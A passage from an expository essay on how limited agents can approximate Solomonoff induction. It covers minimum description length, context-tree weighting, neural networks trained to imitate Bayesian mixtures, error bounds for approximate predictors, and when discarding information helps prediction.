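A model that is wrong 40% of the time can thus be worth using even if it takes 29,000 bits, about as much as 3,600 characters of text. A 20,000-bit model with this error rate scores about 9,000 bits better than "fair coin", which loses one bit per symbol, and so has 2^9,000 times the weight. A 30,000-bit model with the same error rate scores only about 950 bits worse than "fair coin", but has almost no influence. It would catch up after about 33,000 more symbols, because the limit on length grows in proportion to the data, so any model that stays right more than half the time eventually passes the test.

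The limits on length are much tighter when data are few and the advantage over chance is small. For the 12,600 trading days in the stock-price example, a rule that is right on 52% of days can be at most about 14.5 bits long, which is less than two characters of text. A rule that is right on 55% of days can be up to 91 bits long. The 100-bit rule from the previous section would narrowly fail after 50 years of prices and pass after 55 years.

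This strictness is needed because longer descriptions allow more rules, and with enough rules to choose from, one will fit by luck. If the market moves like a fair coin, the probability that a given rule is right on at least 52% of the days is at most 2^−14.5, or about 1 in 24,000. Someone who tries millions of rules should expect to find a few worthless ones that do this well.

### Two-part codes and minimum description length

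A description that gives first a model and then whatever the model leaves unsaid is a two-part code. Its length is

L(model) + L(data given the model)

where the second part is the model's log loss on the data. The rule of choosing the model with the shortest two-part code is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Poland and Hutter trace it to work by Chris Wallace and David Boulton in 1968 and Jorma Rissanen in 1978.

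MDL measures both a model's length and its errors in bits, so it can trade simplicity against accuracy without a separate judgement about how much each matters. Suppose one model is 500 bits long and errs on 10% of symbols, and another is 5,000 bits long and errs on 9%. Over a million symbols, the longer model needs about 32,500 fewer bits of corrections, which outweighs its extra 4,500 bits of length, so MDL selects it. Over 100,000 symbols, it needs only about 3,300 fewer, so MDL selects the shorter model. The choice changes at around 138,000 symbols.

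The mixture also uses the length of a model's two-part code. A model's updated weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data, which equals 2 to the power of minus that length. In *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, Manfred supposed that limited agents would combine models by some weighting of both length and fit, and the regret bound supports this weighting. MDL differs from the mixture only in keeping just the model with the greatest weight.

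An agent's work is much easier if it keeps one model and drops the rest. Poland and Hutter point out that many ordinary machine learning methods do this, at least approximately. An engineer who trains a neural network with a complexity penalty, then forecasts with that network alone, is in effect looking for a short two-part code.

### The price of relying on a single model

In the toy mixture from the first section, after the data 00, the two-part code takes 1 + 2 = 3 bits with "fair coin" and 2 + 0 = 2 bits with "always 0". MDL therefore selects "always 0" and forecasts another 0 with probability 1, while the mixture gives it probability 5/6. If the next symbol is 1, MDL's log loss is infinite. A fair coin produces 001 with probability 1/8, so MDL's expected log loss is also infinite when the data come from a fair coin. Poland and Hutter therefore measured MDL's errors mainly by squared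 differences between probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

Poland and Hutter assumed that the true source is on the list of models and has a length of K bits. Solomonoff's bound then limits the mixture's total expected squared error, counted on both symbols, to 0.69·K. For MDL, they proved a bound of 21·2^K. Both bounds are finite, so both methods learn the source, but the MDL bound grows exponentially with K. For K = 10, the bounds are 6.9 for the mixture and about 21,500 for MDL. For K = 100, they are 69 and about 3 × 10^31.

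One of their examples shows that the gap is real. It has 1,024 models, each with a ten-bit code. The true model prints 1s forever. Each of the others prints 1s and then switches permanently to 0s, with one model switching at each symbol from the 1st to the 1,023rd. At each of these steps, the model about to switch still fits all the earlier symbols, and its code is as short as the true model's. A forecaster who uses one model and breaks ties unluckily picks that model at each step and is wrong 1,023 times in a row.

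Poland and Hutter also considered a more careful kind of MDL, in which the forecaster compares the length of the shortest code for the data followed by a 0 with that of the shortest code for the data followed by a 1. In this example the two lengths are always equal, so the forecast is 1/2 each time and the squared errors sum to about 512. The mixture takes account of how many models predict each bit. At the first step, 1,023 of the 1,024 models predict a 1, and the mixture's squared errors over the whole sequence sum to about 1.3.

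A large total error is less serious if it builds up slowly. In a second example, the true source is a fair coin and the rival models are coins with biases increasingly close to 1/2. The sum of MDL's squared errors again grows in proportion to the number of models, but the error at step n falls roughly as 1/n for a very long time, which Poland and Hutter call tolerable in practice. The example with the switching models is more worrying because the error stays large at every step until the models run out.

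Using a single model also has one advantage over the mixture, because its forecasts can be made to converge to the true probabilities on every typical sequence. The mixture's forecasts converge with probability 1, which still allows them to fail on some sequences. Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed a universal mixture that fails on a sequence that is typical of its source by every algorithmic test. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, removed such exceptions by choosing the model with the smallest value of three times its length plus its log loss. Because length is penalized more heavily, only finitely many models can ever score as well as the true model on such a sequence. If the sequence is not typical of one of these models, that model's score keeps getting worse relative to the true model's, so eventually only models with the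 right forecasts remain. Milovanov's bound on the total expected error is still exponential, of order K·2^(1.5K).

### Searches that stop short of the best score

All these results assume that the forecaster finds the model with the best score. A limited agent usually stops at one that is merely good. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, asked how far short of the best score a search can stop before the guarantee fails. They used a general form of the score,

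λ·L(model) + L(data given the model)

where the number λ sets how heavily length counts. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1 and Milovanov's rule has λ = 3. As in Poland and Hutter's work, the true source is on the list of models. At each step, the agent may use any model whose score is within some slack of the best one.

If the slack is a fixed number of bits, C, and λ is at least 1, the total expected squared error stays finite. Li and colleagues' bound is 336·λ·2^(C/λ)·2^K. The proof uses the fact that a wrong model stays within the slack only if it hasn't given the data a much smaller probability than the true source did. Whenever the model's forecasts differ from the true ones, the ratio of its probability to the true source's tends to shrink, and it shrinks faster when the difference is bigger. Once the ratio falls below a threshold c, the model no longer qualifies, and until then its expected squared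 errors sum to at most 8/√c. For a model as long as the true one and a slack of 10 bits, c is 2^−10 and the limit is 256.

There are infinitely many wrong models, so these limits must also add up to a finite number. Longer models have higher thresholds and therefore smaller limits, and Li and colleagues could make the sum converge for λ above 1. For the boundary case λ = 1, they needed a separate argument that uses Poland and Hutter's bound.

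A finite bound can still be too large to be useful. With λ = 1, a slack of 1,000 bits multiplies the bound by 2^1,000. A heavier penalty on length reduces this factor, λ·2^(C/λ), to only about 1,900 at λ = 693. But an agent with that penalty will keep using models that are too simple for longer, because each extra bit of length must reduce log loss by 693 bits. Li and colleagues also showed that the bound has nearly the right form by building lists of models on which the error does grow at about this rate. In these lists, many false models qualify one after another, each just before it makes a mistake.

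With a fixed slack and λ below 1, the guarantee can fail completely, because memorising the data can give a lower score than describing them as random. Take 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and λ = 0.9. The model "fair coin" has a log loss of 1,000 bits and almost no length, so its score is about 1,000. A program that stores the tosses has no log loss and a length of slightly over 1,000 bits, so its score is slightly over 900. The agent therefore selects the stored record, which forecasts the next toss with certainty. If the agent memorises the data again after every toss, its error stays just as large forever.

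A commenter on Manfred's companion essay suggested making the weights of long programs fall faster than 2^−length, which amounts to setting λ above 1. The mixture works with λ = 1 because the programs that memorise the tosses make different predictions for the next one and largely cancel out, which can't happen when an agent picks only one program.

Engineers often stop a search when the result is within a few per cent of the best possible. Li and colleagues proved that this criterion can fail for every value of λ and every percentage, however small. The allowed gap grows with the amount of data, so a model that is wrong by a constant amount per symbol may never exceed it.

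For example, if a coin lands 1 with probability 0.4, the true model loses 0.971 bits per toss and "fair coin" loses 1 bit, which is 2.99% more. A slack of 3% therefore always admits "fair coin" on a sequence in which 40% of the tosses are 1s. Its forecasts are always off by 0.1, so the squared errors, counted on both symbols, grow by 0.02 per toss indefinitely. A fixed slack of 1,000 bits excludes "fair coin" once its extra loss of 0.029 bits per toss adds up to 1,000 bits. This takes about 34,400 typical tosses, if we ignore the lengths of the two models. By then the squared errors have reached about 690, and they grow no further.

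Li and colleagues' proof for λ of at least 1 works the same way, with a fair coin as the truth and a slightly biased coin as the wrong model. They showed that, from some point on, the biased coin qualifies at each step with at least 84% probability.

These failures aren't inevitable, because many models may lie within the slack and a particular search may well settle on a good one. The score alone doesn't guarantee good forecasts, however, so they would then be due to how the search works. The result also means an agent must search more precisely as its data grow. A slack of 1,000 bits is about 0.1% of the best score after a million tosses of the biased coin, and 0.0001% after a billion.

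### When the true source is not on the list

The guarantee for λ of at least 1 assumes that one of the models is true. The universal list meets this condition whenever the source is computable, but a limited agent's much shorter list may not. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) worked out what happens without the assumption for rules that label examples. They scored each rule by λ times its length plus the bits needed to number its pattern of errors, as in the ideal code above.

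Their worst case shows how ordinary MDL goes wrong. Suppose the label of each example is a coin toss, and the example itself is an endless string of bits. The first bit matches the label 90% of the time, and every later bit matches it 75% of the time, independently of the others. Each rule on the list predicts the label by copying one of these bits. The best rule copies the first bit, errs on 10% of examples and takes only about 3 bits to describe.

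With 1,000 training examples, correcting the best rule's errors takes about 469 bits. But among about the first 2^420 later bits, at least one will almost certainly match all 1,000 labels by chance. A rule that uses this bit needs no corrections, and specifying the bit's position takes about 420 bits plus a small overhead. MDL with λ = 1 therefore selects this rule, even though it errs on 25% of new examples. More data won't help, because both code lengths grow in proportion to the number of examples.

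In this case, the later bits taken together predict the label almost perfectly, so the best rule's errors are not noise. No rule on the list can express this relationship, so the list contains no true model. If the errors had been noise independent of the examples, MDL with λ = 1 would eventually have found the best rule.

Zhu and Srebro calculated the worst possible long-run error rate exactly. When the best rule errs at rate p and λ = 1, it is 1 − 2^(−H(p)), which equals an upper limit that Manoj and Srebro had proved for the shortest exact program. For p = 10%, this is about 28%. For the same p, Zhu and Srebro's formulas give 48% for λ = 1/2, 17% for λ = 2 and 11% for λ = 10, and no fixed λ brings the rate down to 10%.

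To match the best rule in the long run, the agent has to increase λ as the data grow. Zhu and Srebro recommend raising it in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so 100 times as much data makes λ ten times as large. The excess error then shrinks almost as fast as the square root grows. If λ grows faster, in proportion to the number of examples and with a large enough constant, the agent may keep choosing the shortest rule whatever the data, and its error rate can come arbitrarily close to 50%.

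## Training one predictor to imitate the ideal mixture

An agent that relies on a single model loses the averaging that keeps a mixture's errors small. If the agent limits its list of models to a class with a convenient structure, it can use a shortcut to compute the exact average. For richer lists, engineers can train a neural network to produce the forecasts that the average would give.

### Averaging over every context tree

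*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) gives such a shortcut for sources in which the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols. In one of its examples, the probability of a 1 is 0.1 after a 1, 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. A forecaster who knows this source looks back one symbol and, if that symbol is a 0, looks back one more. These rules form a tree in which each branching depends on an earlier symbol and each endpoint, or leaf, has its own probability of a 1.

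A simple code describes the shape of a tree, with a 1 for each branching and a 0 for each leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth D need no symbol because they can't branch. With D = 3, the example tree has the code 11000, so its prior weight is 2^−5. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this code length as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

There are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and more than 10^181 of depth up to 10, so nobody could run them one by one. Context-tree weighting instead keeps two counts for each context, meaning each possible string of up to D preceding symbols. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context so far, a leaf at that context forecasts another 0 with probability (a + ½)/(a + b + 1). This is itself an average over every probability that the leaf might have. Multiplying a leaf's successive forecasts gives P_leaf(s), the probability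 of all the symbols that followed context s. The method then combines contexts from the longest to the shortest:

P(s) = ½·P_leaf(s) + ½·P(0s)·P(1s)

The contexts 0s and 1s extend s one symbol further back. At the maximum depth, P(s) is P_leaf(s). For the empty context, P is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

Multiplying the two sums saves computation because the subtrees at 0s and 1s predict different symbols in the data, and any subtree on one side can be paired with any on the other. With 26 possible subtrees on each side, one multiplication covers all 676 pairs. The same saving occurs at every level. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the final number is exactly the weighted sum over all trees up to the maximum depth, for an alphabet of any finite size.

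For example, suppose D = 1 and the data are 01010101, preceded by a 1. Only two trees are possible, a single leaf and a tree with one branching, and each starts with a weight of ½. The single leaf groups all the data together, four zeros and four ones, and assigns them a probability of 0.0011. The branching tree separates the symbols that follow a 1, which are all zeros, from those that follow a 0, which are all ones. It assigns each group a probability of 0.273, so its probability for the data is 0.0748 and its share of the weight rises to 98.6%. The branching tree gives a probability of 0.9 that the next symbol is 0, and the single leaf gives 0.5, so the mixture gives 0.894.

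Each new symbol changes the counts in only D + 1 contexts. For D = 24, each symbol requires 25 updates, although the number of trees has nearly three million digits. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) adapts the method for an agent and states that the time per forecast is proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of models.

Willems and colleagues also bounded the regret on every sequence. For the three-leaf example and a million symbols, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of the best source with that tree by at most 5 bits for the shape of the tree and about 10.2 bits for each leaf, or 35.5 bits in total. Unlike the bound for Solomonoff induction, this one grows with the data, by half the logarithm of their length for each leaf, because a leaf's probability can be any number between 0 and 1 and the forecaster has to estimate it ever more precisely. They showed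 that this growth matches a known lower limit, so it isn't a flaw in the method.

This efficiency requires a narrow class of models. For example, a very short program can print the sequence in which a 1 appears after one zero, then after two, then after three, and so on. But once the runs of zeros are longer than D, the last D symbols before each 1 are all zeros, just as they are before many of the zeros, so no tree on the list can predict when the next 1 will come.

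### Why training produces a mixture

For most richer classes no such shortcut is known, but training can take its place. Suppose an engineer generates 700,000 sequences from the three models in the first section, in proportion to their prior weights: 400,000 from "fair coin", 200,000 from "always 0" and 100,000 from "alternating". About 300,000 of the sequences begin with 00, 100,000 from the coin and 200,000 from "always 0". The next symbol is a 0 in about 250,000 of them. A predictor that sees only the sequences, and not which model generated each, therefore has the lowest log loss after 00 if it gives a 0 a probability of 5/6. This is the mixture's forecast, and the predictor can learn it without anyone calculating the models' weights after 00.

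The same holds for any prior. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn from the prior, the sequences as a whole follow the mixture ξ. The average total log loss of a predictor ρ is then

average loss of ρ = average loss of ξ + KL(ξ‖ρ)

The last term is the KL divergence of ρ from the mixture over whole sequences. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as the mixture does.

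In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review a decade of work on this idea, which they call amortised Bayesian prediction. The averaging takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, during training. Afterwards the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read. Its predictions match the mixture's exactly if the network can represent the mixture and training finds the best parameters, but neither condition is guaranteed.

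### Comparing networks with the exact answer

Context trees make a good test because the right forecasts are known. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 256-bit sequences from randomly drawn trees of depth up to 24. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, predicted 6,000 new sequences as well as context-tree weighting did. On a sample sequence, its forecasts were nearly identical to the exact ones at every step. The largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal summary, did almost as well.

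The average behind this match mostly reflects simple sources, because half of the trees drawn in this way are a single leaf and contexts of 11 or more symbols are rare. The match also did not extend past the training length of 256 symbols. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers' errors rose sharply after symbol 256 and were often ten times those of the other networks. Genewein and colleagues suspect the cause is how Transformers encode a symbol's position, since those later positions never occurred in training. The LSTMs got worse more slowly, while context-tree weighting works at any length.

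### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues then replaced the trees with random programs, so the target became a limited version of Solomonoff's mixture. They drew instructions at random from a programming language with seven instructions and ran each program for up to 1,000 steps. The networks learned to predict the outputs, which had up to 256 symbols. Drawing instructions at random favours simple programs, because each extra instruction makes a particular program seven times less likely. A network that matched the distribution of the outputs perfectly would approach the universal mixture as the limits on the programs were raised, though Grau-Moya and colleagues call the necessary assumptions about capacity and training unrealistic.

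The exact mixture can't be computed here, so the paper compares the networks with an upper bound on the mixture's loss. To calculate the bound for each output, it removes redundant instructions from the program that generated the output and counts 2.81 bits for each remaining instruction. Every network had a lower loss than this bound, without access to the programs, and larger networks did better. But the bound counts only one of the many programs that can print the same output, so the mixture's actual loss may be far lower. The comparison therefore can't show how close the networks came to the mixture.

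Most of the training data were also uninteresting, because only about 1 random program in 5,000 printed anything irregular. Grau-Moya and colleagues built a sampler that favours promising combinations of instructions, which raised that share 137-fold, to 2.5%. They proved that such a sampler still leads to a universal mixture if it can produce every finite beginning of a program and gives no single infinite program a positive probability. They did not have time to retrain the networks on the new sampler's data. The networks trained on the original outputs did slightly better than before on tasks such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, which suggests that they had learned some generally useful patterns.

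### Does ordinary text work as well?

Genewein and colleagues argue that large collections of text and code serve the same purpose as random programs, since people and software produce them by many different processes. They cite a test of Chinchilla 70B, an older language model trained on text alone. It compressed images to 48% of their original size and speech recordings to 21%, while the specialised formats achieved 61.7% for images (PNG) and 30.3% for speech (FLAC). Small Transformers trained on text made the same images larger. These figures exclude the length of the model itself. A two-part code that includes Chinchilla is about 140 times as long as the gigabyte of images it encodes.

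*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weights programs by 2^−length, since a compressor can exploit statistical regularities without using that weighting. The objection is correct, as the training argument shows. The mixture over the sources that supplied the training data achieves the lowest loss, and that mixture is universal only if the set of sources is. Good compression of unfamiliar kinds of data is evidence that a model's prior is broad, but it doesn't identify the prior.

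There is also direct evidence that language models aren't exact Bayesian forecasters. If the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. Genewein and colleagues attribute these to imperfect training and limited capacity, and they list bounding the effects of such imperfections as an open problem.

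### What a small excess loss can hide

Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng supplied such bounds later in 2026, in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They assumed that a predictor's average total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. For a source of prior weight w, they proved that the predictor's total expected squared error, counted on all symbols, is at most

1.10·(log(1/w) + η/w)

For the exact mixture, the corresponding bound is 0.69·log(1/w). The new term arises because a source of weight w generates only a fraction w of the training sequences, so losing B extra bits on that source raises the predictor's average loss by only about wB. An average excess loss of η therefore allows roughly η/w extra bits on one source.

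| Prior weight of the source | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−5 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 2^−10 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2^−20 | 14 | 11,500 |
| 2^−30 | 21 | 11.8 million |

Errors of this size can occur. Suppose a source always prints one particular sequence, and the mixture gives the first part of that sequence a probability of 2^−20. A predictor could copy the mixture's forecasts everywhere except at the next N steps of this sequence, where it forecasts 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. Replacing any forecast with 1/2 adds at most one bit to the expected loss at that step. The mixture gives a probability of at most 2^−20 to reaching each of these steps, so the changes add at most N × 2^−20 bits to the average loss. With η = 0.01, N can be 10,485.

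The source itself always reaches these steps. The right forecast there gives the next symbol probability 1, so each forecast of 1/2 adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240. But someone testing the predictor on sequences drawn from the mixture would encounter the damaged stretch only about once in a million sequences. Averaged over all the symbols up to the end of that stretch, the excess loss is less than a millionth of a bit per symbol.

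Li and Teng showed that the bound is tight for the universal mixture by using rare beginnings that no other source makes much more likely. Each beginning is a string of m ones, a zero and m further bits, and is followed by zeros forever. For every m, at least one of these strings has no program shorter than m bits, and the universal mixture gives it a probability of order 2^−K, where K is its complexity. The worst-case error is therefore of order η·2^K for infinitely many sources, however small η is.

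These results show that a network's errors can be uneven even when its average loss is low. A real network's errors might be spread more evenly, but in the experiments with random programs, the networks' errors did grow with the length of the program that generated the data.

No computable predictor can stay within a finite number of bits of the universal mixture on sequences of unlimited length. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on some computable sequence, but Li and Teng's proof gives a finite bound on the predictor's excess log loss on each source whenever η is finite. A trained network can therefore have a finite η only up to some fixed length. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proved that the exponential penalty also arises for computable predictors at suitable fixed lengths.

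### Averages over many sources

The guarantee is much stronger for the average over sources. If the test sources come from the same prior as the training data, the predictor's expected squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69·η, or 0.007 for η = 0.01. If the damaged source above has weight 2^−20, its error of 5,240 adds only 0.005 to the average, which is within this bound.

Li and Teng derived this from an identity. At each step, the average squared distance from the sources' forecasts to any other forecast equals their average squared distance from the mixture's forecast, plus the squared distance between the mixture's forecast and that other forecast. The first term is the mixture's error, and the second is the error added by the approximation. The sources' contributions total at most η, so the sources can't all reach their worst case together. Averaging their separate worst-case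 bounds would ignore this limit and give a useless result, because each of the infinitely many sources would contribute about η.

Users rarely draw their problems from the training prior. Li and Teng therefore considered a test prior that gives no source more than C times its training weight. The average excess error is then at most

0.69·(√(log C) + √(Cη))²

The bound is relative to the mixture built for the new prior. Setting C = 1 gives the average-case result, and C = 1/w covers a test on one source of weight w. For a family of sources that makes up one in a million training sequences, C is a million and the bound is about 7,560 with η = 0.01. If engineers raise the family's share to 5% and reach the same η on the new data, the bound falls to 4.4. This supports adding artificial data for rare but important tasks. Changing the programming language also changes the prior, but the guarantee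 is weaker because C can be as large as 4^c if translation takes c bits. For c = 10, that is about a million.

Besides adding data, engineers can change what the training minimises. If the training sequences have category labels, they can minimise the largest excess loss in any category instead of the overall average. The error in a rare category then depends on that category's own excess loss, and the network needs no labels after training. Engineers can also train on the square of each sequence's log loss, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. In the bound, √(η/w) then replaces η/w, with η measured in squared bits, and there is an extra small term that grows with the logarithm of the length.

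### Measuring the excess

All these guarantees depend on η, which is hard to measure. A network's observed loss is the mixture's loss plus the excess. One can calculate the mixture's loss and subtract it for context trees, but not for random programs or human text. A falling loss on fresh data from the training distribution still means that η is shrinking, because the mixture's loss is fixed. Suwandi points out that a low loss on the training sample, or on unrelated text, doesn't establish any particular value of η.

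If an event never occurs in the training data, the network may give it a probability of zero, and the log loss is then infinite if the event occurs later. Li and Teng avoided this problem by using squared error to measure the network's distance from the mixture. They proved that the part of this distance due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely possible sequence. If all sequences of 256 bits are possible, that probability is at most 2^−256, and the bound is uninformative until there are more than 2^500 training sequences.

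Even if the excess is exactly zero, the predictor is guaranteed to match the ideal mixture only on the forecasts that training scored. For example, the Transformers collapsed after symbol 256, beyond which training had scored no forecasts. The guarantee is also missing when an agent's own choices lead it into situations that were absent from its training data.

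## When throwing information away helps prediction

The predictors described so far try to forecast every symbol they receive, whereas the practical methods Manfred had in mind smooth the data or filter some of it out. A well-known theorem about the value of information seems to imply that smoothing or filtering the data is a mistake.

### Free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Suppose an agent must choose an action and can make an observation first without giving anything up. Good proved that the agent's expected payoff, calculated from its own probabilities, is at least as high if the agent observes before choosing as if it doesn't. The expected payoff is strictly higher if some possible result would lead the agent to a better choice.

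For example, an agent might score one point for guessing the next symbol correctly and believe that the symbol has a 60% chance of being 0. If it guesses 0, its expected score is 0.6. If it gets a free hint that is right 80% of the time, it can follow the hint and raise its expected score to 0.8. If the hint is right only 55% of the time, the agent should guess 0 whatever the hint, and its expected score stays at 0.6. The weak hint does no harm because the agent can ignore it. Good's general proof uses the same fact, that an agent that has looked at the information can still take the action it would have taken without looking.

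Smoothing or binning data can never lower an ideal forecaster's expected log loss. Knowing the data lowers that loss on a future event by the mutual information between the data and the event, which is never negative. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that no processing of the data can increase this mutual information.

Limited agents don't meet the conditions of these results, because using information always takes some computation. They also tend to replace the ideal calculation with a simpler method that estimates some quantities from the data, and each additional quantity adds error.

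The stock-price example shows how large this error can be. Suppose an agent has 12,600 days of market moves and ten yes-or-no cues for each day. One cue is useful, because the market rises on 55% of its "yes" days and 45% of its "no" days. The other nine are irrelevant. The agent groups days that have the same cue values and forecasts each group from its own past counts, using the formula for the leaves of a context tree. Having to learn the probability for a group of n days adds about ½ log n − 0.4 bits to its loss on average. Using all ten cues gives 1,024 groups of about 12 days each.

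| Cues used | Groups | Cost of learning, in bits | Gain from the useful cue, in bits | Net gain over "fair coin", in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| The useful one | 2 | 12 | 91 | 79 |
| All ten | 1,024 | about 1,400 | 91 | about −1,300 |
| Mixture over all selections of cues | varies | at most 22 | 91 | at least 69 |

The agent that uses all ten cues does far worse than the one that uses none, although it has more information. Good's theorem still holds, because an ideal reasoner would not use the ten-cue agent's method. Unsure which cues matter, it would average over all 1,024 possible selections of cues, as in the last row. With equal prior weights, its total loss is at most 10 bits higher than if it had known the right cue from the start. Each additional cue doubles the number of selections, so 100 cues allow about 10^30. An agent that can't compute such an average,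 and has no shortcut for it, may do better by dropping most of the cues.

### Induction over processed data

Manfred's first way of allowing for approximate models was to attach a list of corrections to them. The second was to apply induction to a processed version of the observations. The agent runs a fixed program f on its data, for instance to replace daily prices with monthly averages, and then predicts the outputs of f.

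Solomonoff's guarantee also applies to the outputs of a function f of the data. If a K-bit program computes the probabilities of the original data and f is m bits long, a program of about K + m bits computes the probabilities of the outputs. For binary outputs, the mixture's total expected squared error is therefore at most about 0.35·(K + m). It can be much lower if the outputs follow a simple rule of their own. A commenter objected that an agent trying to predict all its observations wastes computation on features that hardly matter for its task. Manfred replied that this is why it helps to have a guarantee for functions of the data, such as a filter that removes noise.

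A smooth curve fitted to scattered points misses nearly all of them, so as a model of the raw data it is wrong almost everywhere. But it closely matches a smoothed version of the points. Manfred regards the curve as an accurate model of the smoothed data, and therefore as a good forecast of future smoothed data. It does not precisely predict the next individual point.

Smoothing can create regularities that the source doesn't have. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a day, each result is recorded as 0 or 1, and the filter f averages the last 20 tosses. A forecast that tomorrow's average will equal today's is never off by more than 0.05, because the two averages share 19 of their 20 tosses, but the tosses themselves are unpredictable. A good match with smoothed data is evidence about the source only if it is better than the filter alone would produce. Averages over non-overlapping blocks of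 20 tosses avoid this problem.

The choice of f also matters. If f outputs 0 for any data, an agent can predict its outputs perfectly without learning anything about the data. Manfred gave no rule for choosing f, and noted that a model of the processed data may still overfit or have a systematic bias if it isn't the simplest one. One suggested remedy was to discard more information than seems necessary.

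### Predicting only part of a stream

Some data are useful as input even though the agent has no reason to predict them. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's stream of films, each followed by a label for black-and-white or colour, the labels may look like coin tosses without the films. An agent has to read the films to get the labels right, but it doesn't need to forecast the next frame. Solomonoff's mixture forecasts everything, and its error bound requires a computable source for the whole stream, which the films might not have.

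In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied a simpler stream in which every second bit repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. The first bit of each pair can be anything. Researchers had tried for six years to find out whether Solomonoff induction learns this pattern. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the probability that Solomonoff's mixture assigns to the repeated bit converges to 1. The same holds for the bits that any computable rule fixes, however disorderly the rest of the stream is.

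The proof works only for normalised forecasts, which add up to 1. Suppose that, among the programs that fit the data so far, those that print the correct bit next have 30% of the weight, those that print the wrong bit have 0.1%, and those that print nothing more have 69.9%. Normalisation raises the probability of the correct bit from 30% to 0.3/0.301, or about 99.7%. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a stream of repeated bits on which the unnormalised probability keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed amount. When the whole stream has a computable source, normalisation makes little difference, since the expected missing probability has a finite sum over all predictions.

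Their proof used an unpublished result that other mathematicians had shared privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, so they proved the convergence by a different method, which also gives the two bounds mentioned earlier. The bound for general patterns grows exponentially with the length of the rule, and the bound for time-limited labelling rules grows polynomially. Both include unknown constants, so neither gives a usable number, but we can compare how fast they grow. For a 20-bit rule, one more bit multiplies the general bound by almost 5 and the labelling bound by about 1.2.

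Labels are easier because all the candidate rules make their predictions at the same places. At each label, one can follow the majority of the rules and move those that disagree into another group. Each move at least halves the number of rules that remain together, so 2^k rules form at most about k groups, each of which can be treated almost like a single rule. This argument fails for general patterns, where one rule may fix a bit that another leaves open. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound also holds for those patterns.

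An agent gets a much better guarantee if it takes each film as given instead of trying to predict it. It then averages only over rules for labels, giving a k-bit rule a weight of 2^−k. The correct rule has no log loss, so if it is k bits long, the agent's total log loss on the labels is at most k bits, by the regret bound. The probability that the agent gives to the wrong label is never more than 0.69 times its log loss in bits. Apart from a constant, these probabilities therefore add up to at most 0.69k, or about 14 for a 20-bit rule.

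This bound covers the errors as well as their squares. The ordinary mixture can't match it, because the sum of its unsquared errors can grow without limit even if every film has the label 0. It raises the weight of any hypothesis that predicts the films well, even if that hypothesis gets the labels wrong. The better bound also helps a limited agent, because the regret bound holds for any list of label rules the agent can run.

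Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, avoids the problem in another way, by comparing the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The two can differ only on the bits that the rule covers, so the regret bound applies to those bits alone. This argument doesn't work for Solomonoff's mixture because no program on its list can compute the mixture's forecasts. Kusum therefore gives the programs access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device.

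For this predictor, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length of the rule, plus a constant. The rule may also give a probability, or only a range such as "between 30% and 50%". Lattimore and colleagues left open whether ordinary Solomonoff induction learns rules that give probabilities, and Kusum's proof doesn't settle this. The oracle is no more practical than Solomonoff induction.

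### Summaries that follow their own rules

An agent that can choose what to predict should look for summaries that are easy to forecast. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature is still easy to predict. Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed state with a summary, like temperature, that follows simpler rules of its own.

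In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for cases where the summary's rule has no exceptions. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255.

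They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a summary. A coarse-graining is exact if any two rows with the same summaries still have matching summaries N steps later. In that case, summarising the row first and running a simpler automaton gives the same result as running the full automaton and summarising at the end.

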